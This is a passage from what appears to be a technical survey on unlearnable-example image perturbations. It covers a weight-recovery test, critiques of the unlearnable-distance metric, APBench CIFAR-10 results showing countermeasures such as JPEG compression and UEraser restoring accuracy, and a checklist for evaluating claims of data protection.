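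In their recovery test, they fine-tuned normally trained networks that had failed on clean images, using a fifth of the clean training set and limiting how far the weights could move. Accuracy rose from 11.62% to 72.37% with their noise and from 11.89% to 78.55% with ordinary error-minimizing noise, mostly within a distance of 1. When they fine-tuned on the test images themselves, accuracy reached at least 99.55%, so weights that classify almost perfectly lie very close to weights that fail.

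A trainer with 10,000 clean images could train a new network on them and reach about 80% accuracy or more, so the recovery test isn't a practical threat by itself. It does show that no low bound on accuracy can hold for every set of weights near a normally trained network. A bound for all possible weights would be useless, since some weights classify images well regardless of the training data. To help someone protecting data, a guarantee would have to specify the training methods it covers.

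A low certificate can also come from a fragile surrogate. The certificate for error-minimizing noise was 9.02% with an ordinary surrogate and 15.17% with one trained to tolerate weight noise. The lower figure reflects the damage weight noise does to the ordinary surrogate, not stronger protection.

### Unlearnable distance

Ye and colleagues try to measure unlearnability without relying on test accuracy, which depends on the task and doesn't explain why training failed. They start from the observation that parameters change less when a network trains on unlearnable data. For each layer with parameters θₗ, they compute

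SAL = max over v of | L(θₗ + v) − L(θₗ) |, with the length of v at most 0.05,

where L is the loss on the training data and the other layers stay fixed. SAL stands for sharpness-aware learnability. Ye and colleagues interpret a low value as a sign that the layer can learn little more from the data. Their unlearnable distance compares the distribution of these values in a network trained on perturbed data with the distribution in one trained on clean data.

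The experiment with a new last layer supports the conclusion that adversarial poisons do not make data truly unlearnable, because those poisons left the most useful features.

SAL can also be low just because the network has already fitted the data, as a two-class example shows. If m is the score in favour of the correct label, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)). Lowering m by 0.5 raises the loss by 0.16 when m is 1, but by only 0.0002 when m is 8. Networks fit most unlearnable data faster and more confidently than clean data, which lowers SAL regardless of what they have learned. Comparing networks with equal training loss would be fairer.

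The distance also has no threshold that guarantees low accuracy. It can supplement the other tests, particularly when test accuracy is below chance, but a protector should not use it in place of them.

### The APBench benchmark

Qin and colleagues built APBench to compare methods under the same settings. It includes nine kinds of noise for supervised training, two for training without labels, eight countermeasures and four standard augmentations. It covers CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and a subset of ImageNet, and its code is public.

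The table gives the clean test accuracy, in percent, of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with every training image perturbed. The last column gives the highest accuracy achieved with any countermeasure or augmentation. The best method was UEraser's highest-loss augmentation in most cases, purification with a diffusion model for the adversarial poison, and JPEG compression for one-pixel changes.

| Noise | Ordinary training | JPEG compression | Best result for the trainer |
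|---|---|---|---|
| Class-targeted adversarial poison | 6.27 | 84.08 | 87.75 |
| Autoregressive | 11.74 | 84.75 | 90.12 |
| Synthetic | 13.06 | 80.14 | 92.83 |
| One pixel | 14.69 | 78.48 | 78.48 |
| DeepConfuse | 15.19 | 83.57 | 92.17 |
| Robust error-minimizing | 17.47 | 85.44 | 92.43 |
| Error-minimizing | 20.78 | 80.72 | 93.61 |
| Neural tangent | 22.76 | 68.72 | 86.78 |
| Error-minimizing, pretrained surrogate | 70.38 | 85.21 | 88.44 |

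Eight of the nine methods protect the data well against ordinary training, but none keeps the best result below 78%. A claim of protection depends on the last column, because a trainer with some clean images for validation can try every countermeasure and keep the best model.

The trainer recovered less accuracy on the ImageNet subset, where the best countermeasure tested reached 44.07% with error-minimizing noise and 42.14% with the robust version. The results on small images therefore do not establish how well the noise protects full-size photographs.

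A shared benchmark reduces but does not remove the differences between papers. Qin and colleagues found that grayscale conversion restored accuracy to 92.27% on data perturbed with robust error-minimizing noise, whereas Liu and colleagues measured 69.35%. Their figures for neural tangent noise are close, at 70.41% and 70.55%. APBench's main table gives one figure per combination with no spread across runs, and its plots for partly perturbed data have no clean-only baseline.

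### A checklist of tests

Someone judging a claim can ask whether the protector has done the following:

1. Load the released files, subtract the originals, and report both the largest and the typical change per colour value. Give every competing method the same budget.
2. Train on clean data with the same recipe and check that the result is close to the best known for that network. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this is about 95%.
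3. Make the noise at least twice and train several networks on each version. Report the average and the spread, rerun competing methods, and mark any copied figures.
4. Measure clean test accuracy after every epoch at more than one learning rate, and report the peak and the final value.
5. Count how often the network assigns each true class to each label. Rename the labels using a few hundred clean images and measure the accuracy again.
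6. Train a new last layer on clean images for networks saved early, midway and late in training. Compare the results with random weights and with a whole network trained on the same clean images.
7. Mix perturbed and clean images at several ratios. Compare each mixture with its clean part alone, trained for the same number of steps.
8. Try grayscale conversion, JPEG compression at several qualities, highest-loss augmentation, adversarial training at several radii, orthogonal projection and purification with a diffusion model. Report the highest accuracy, not the average.
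9. Repeat the main tests with a transformer, a fully fine-tuned pretrained network and contrastive learning. If the claim covers other labels or tasks, test those too.
10. Give the method's code to someone who wants to defeat it, and let them design a countermeasure for this particular noise.
11. State how long the data need protection, and repeat the tests on the original release whenever stronger models appear.
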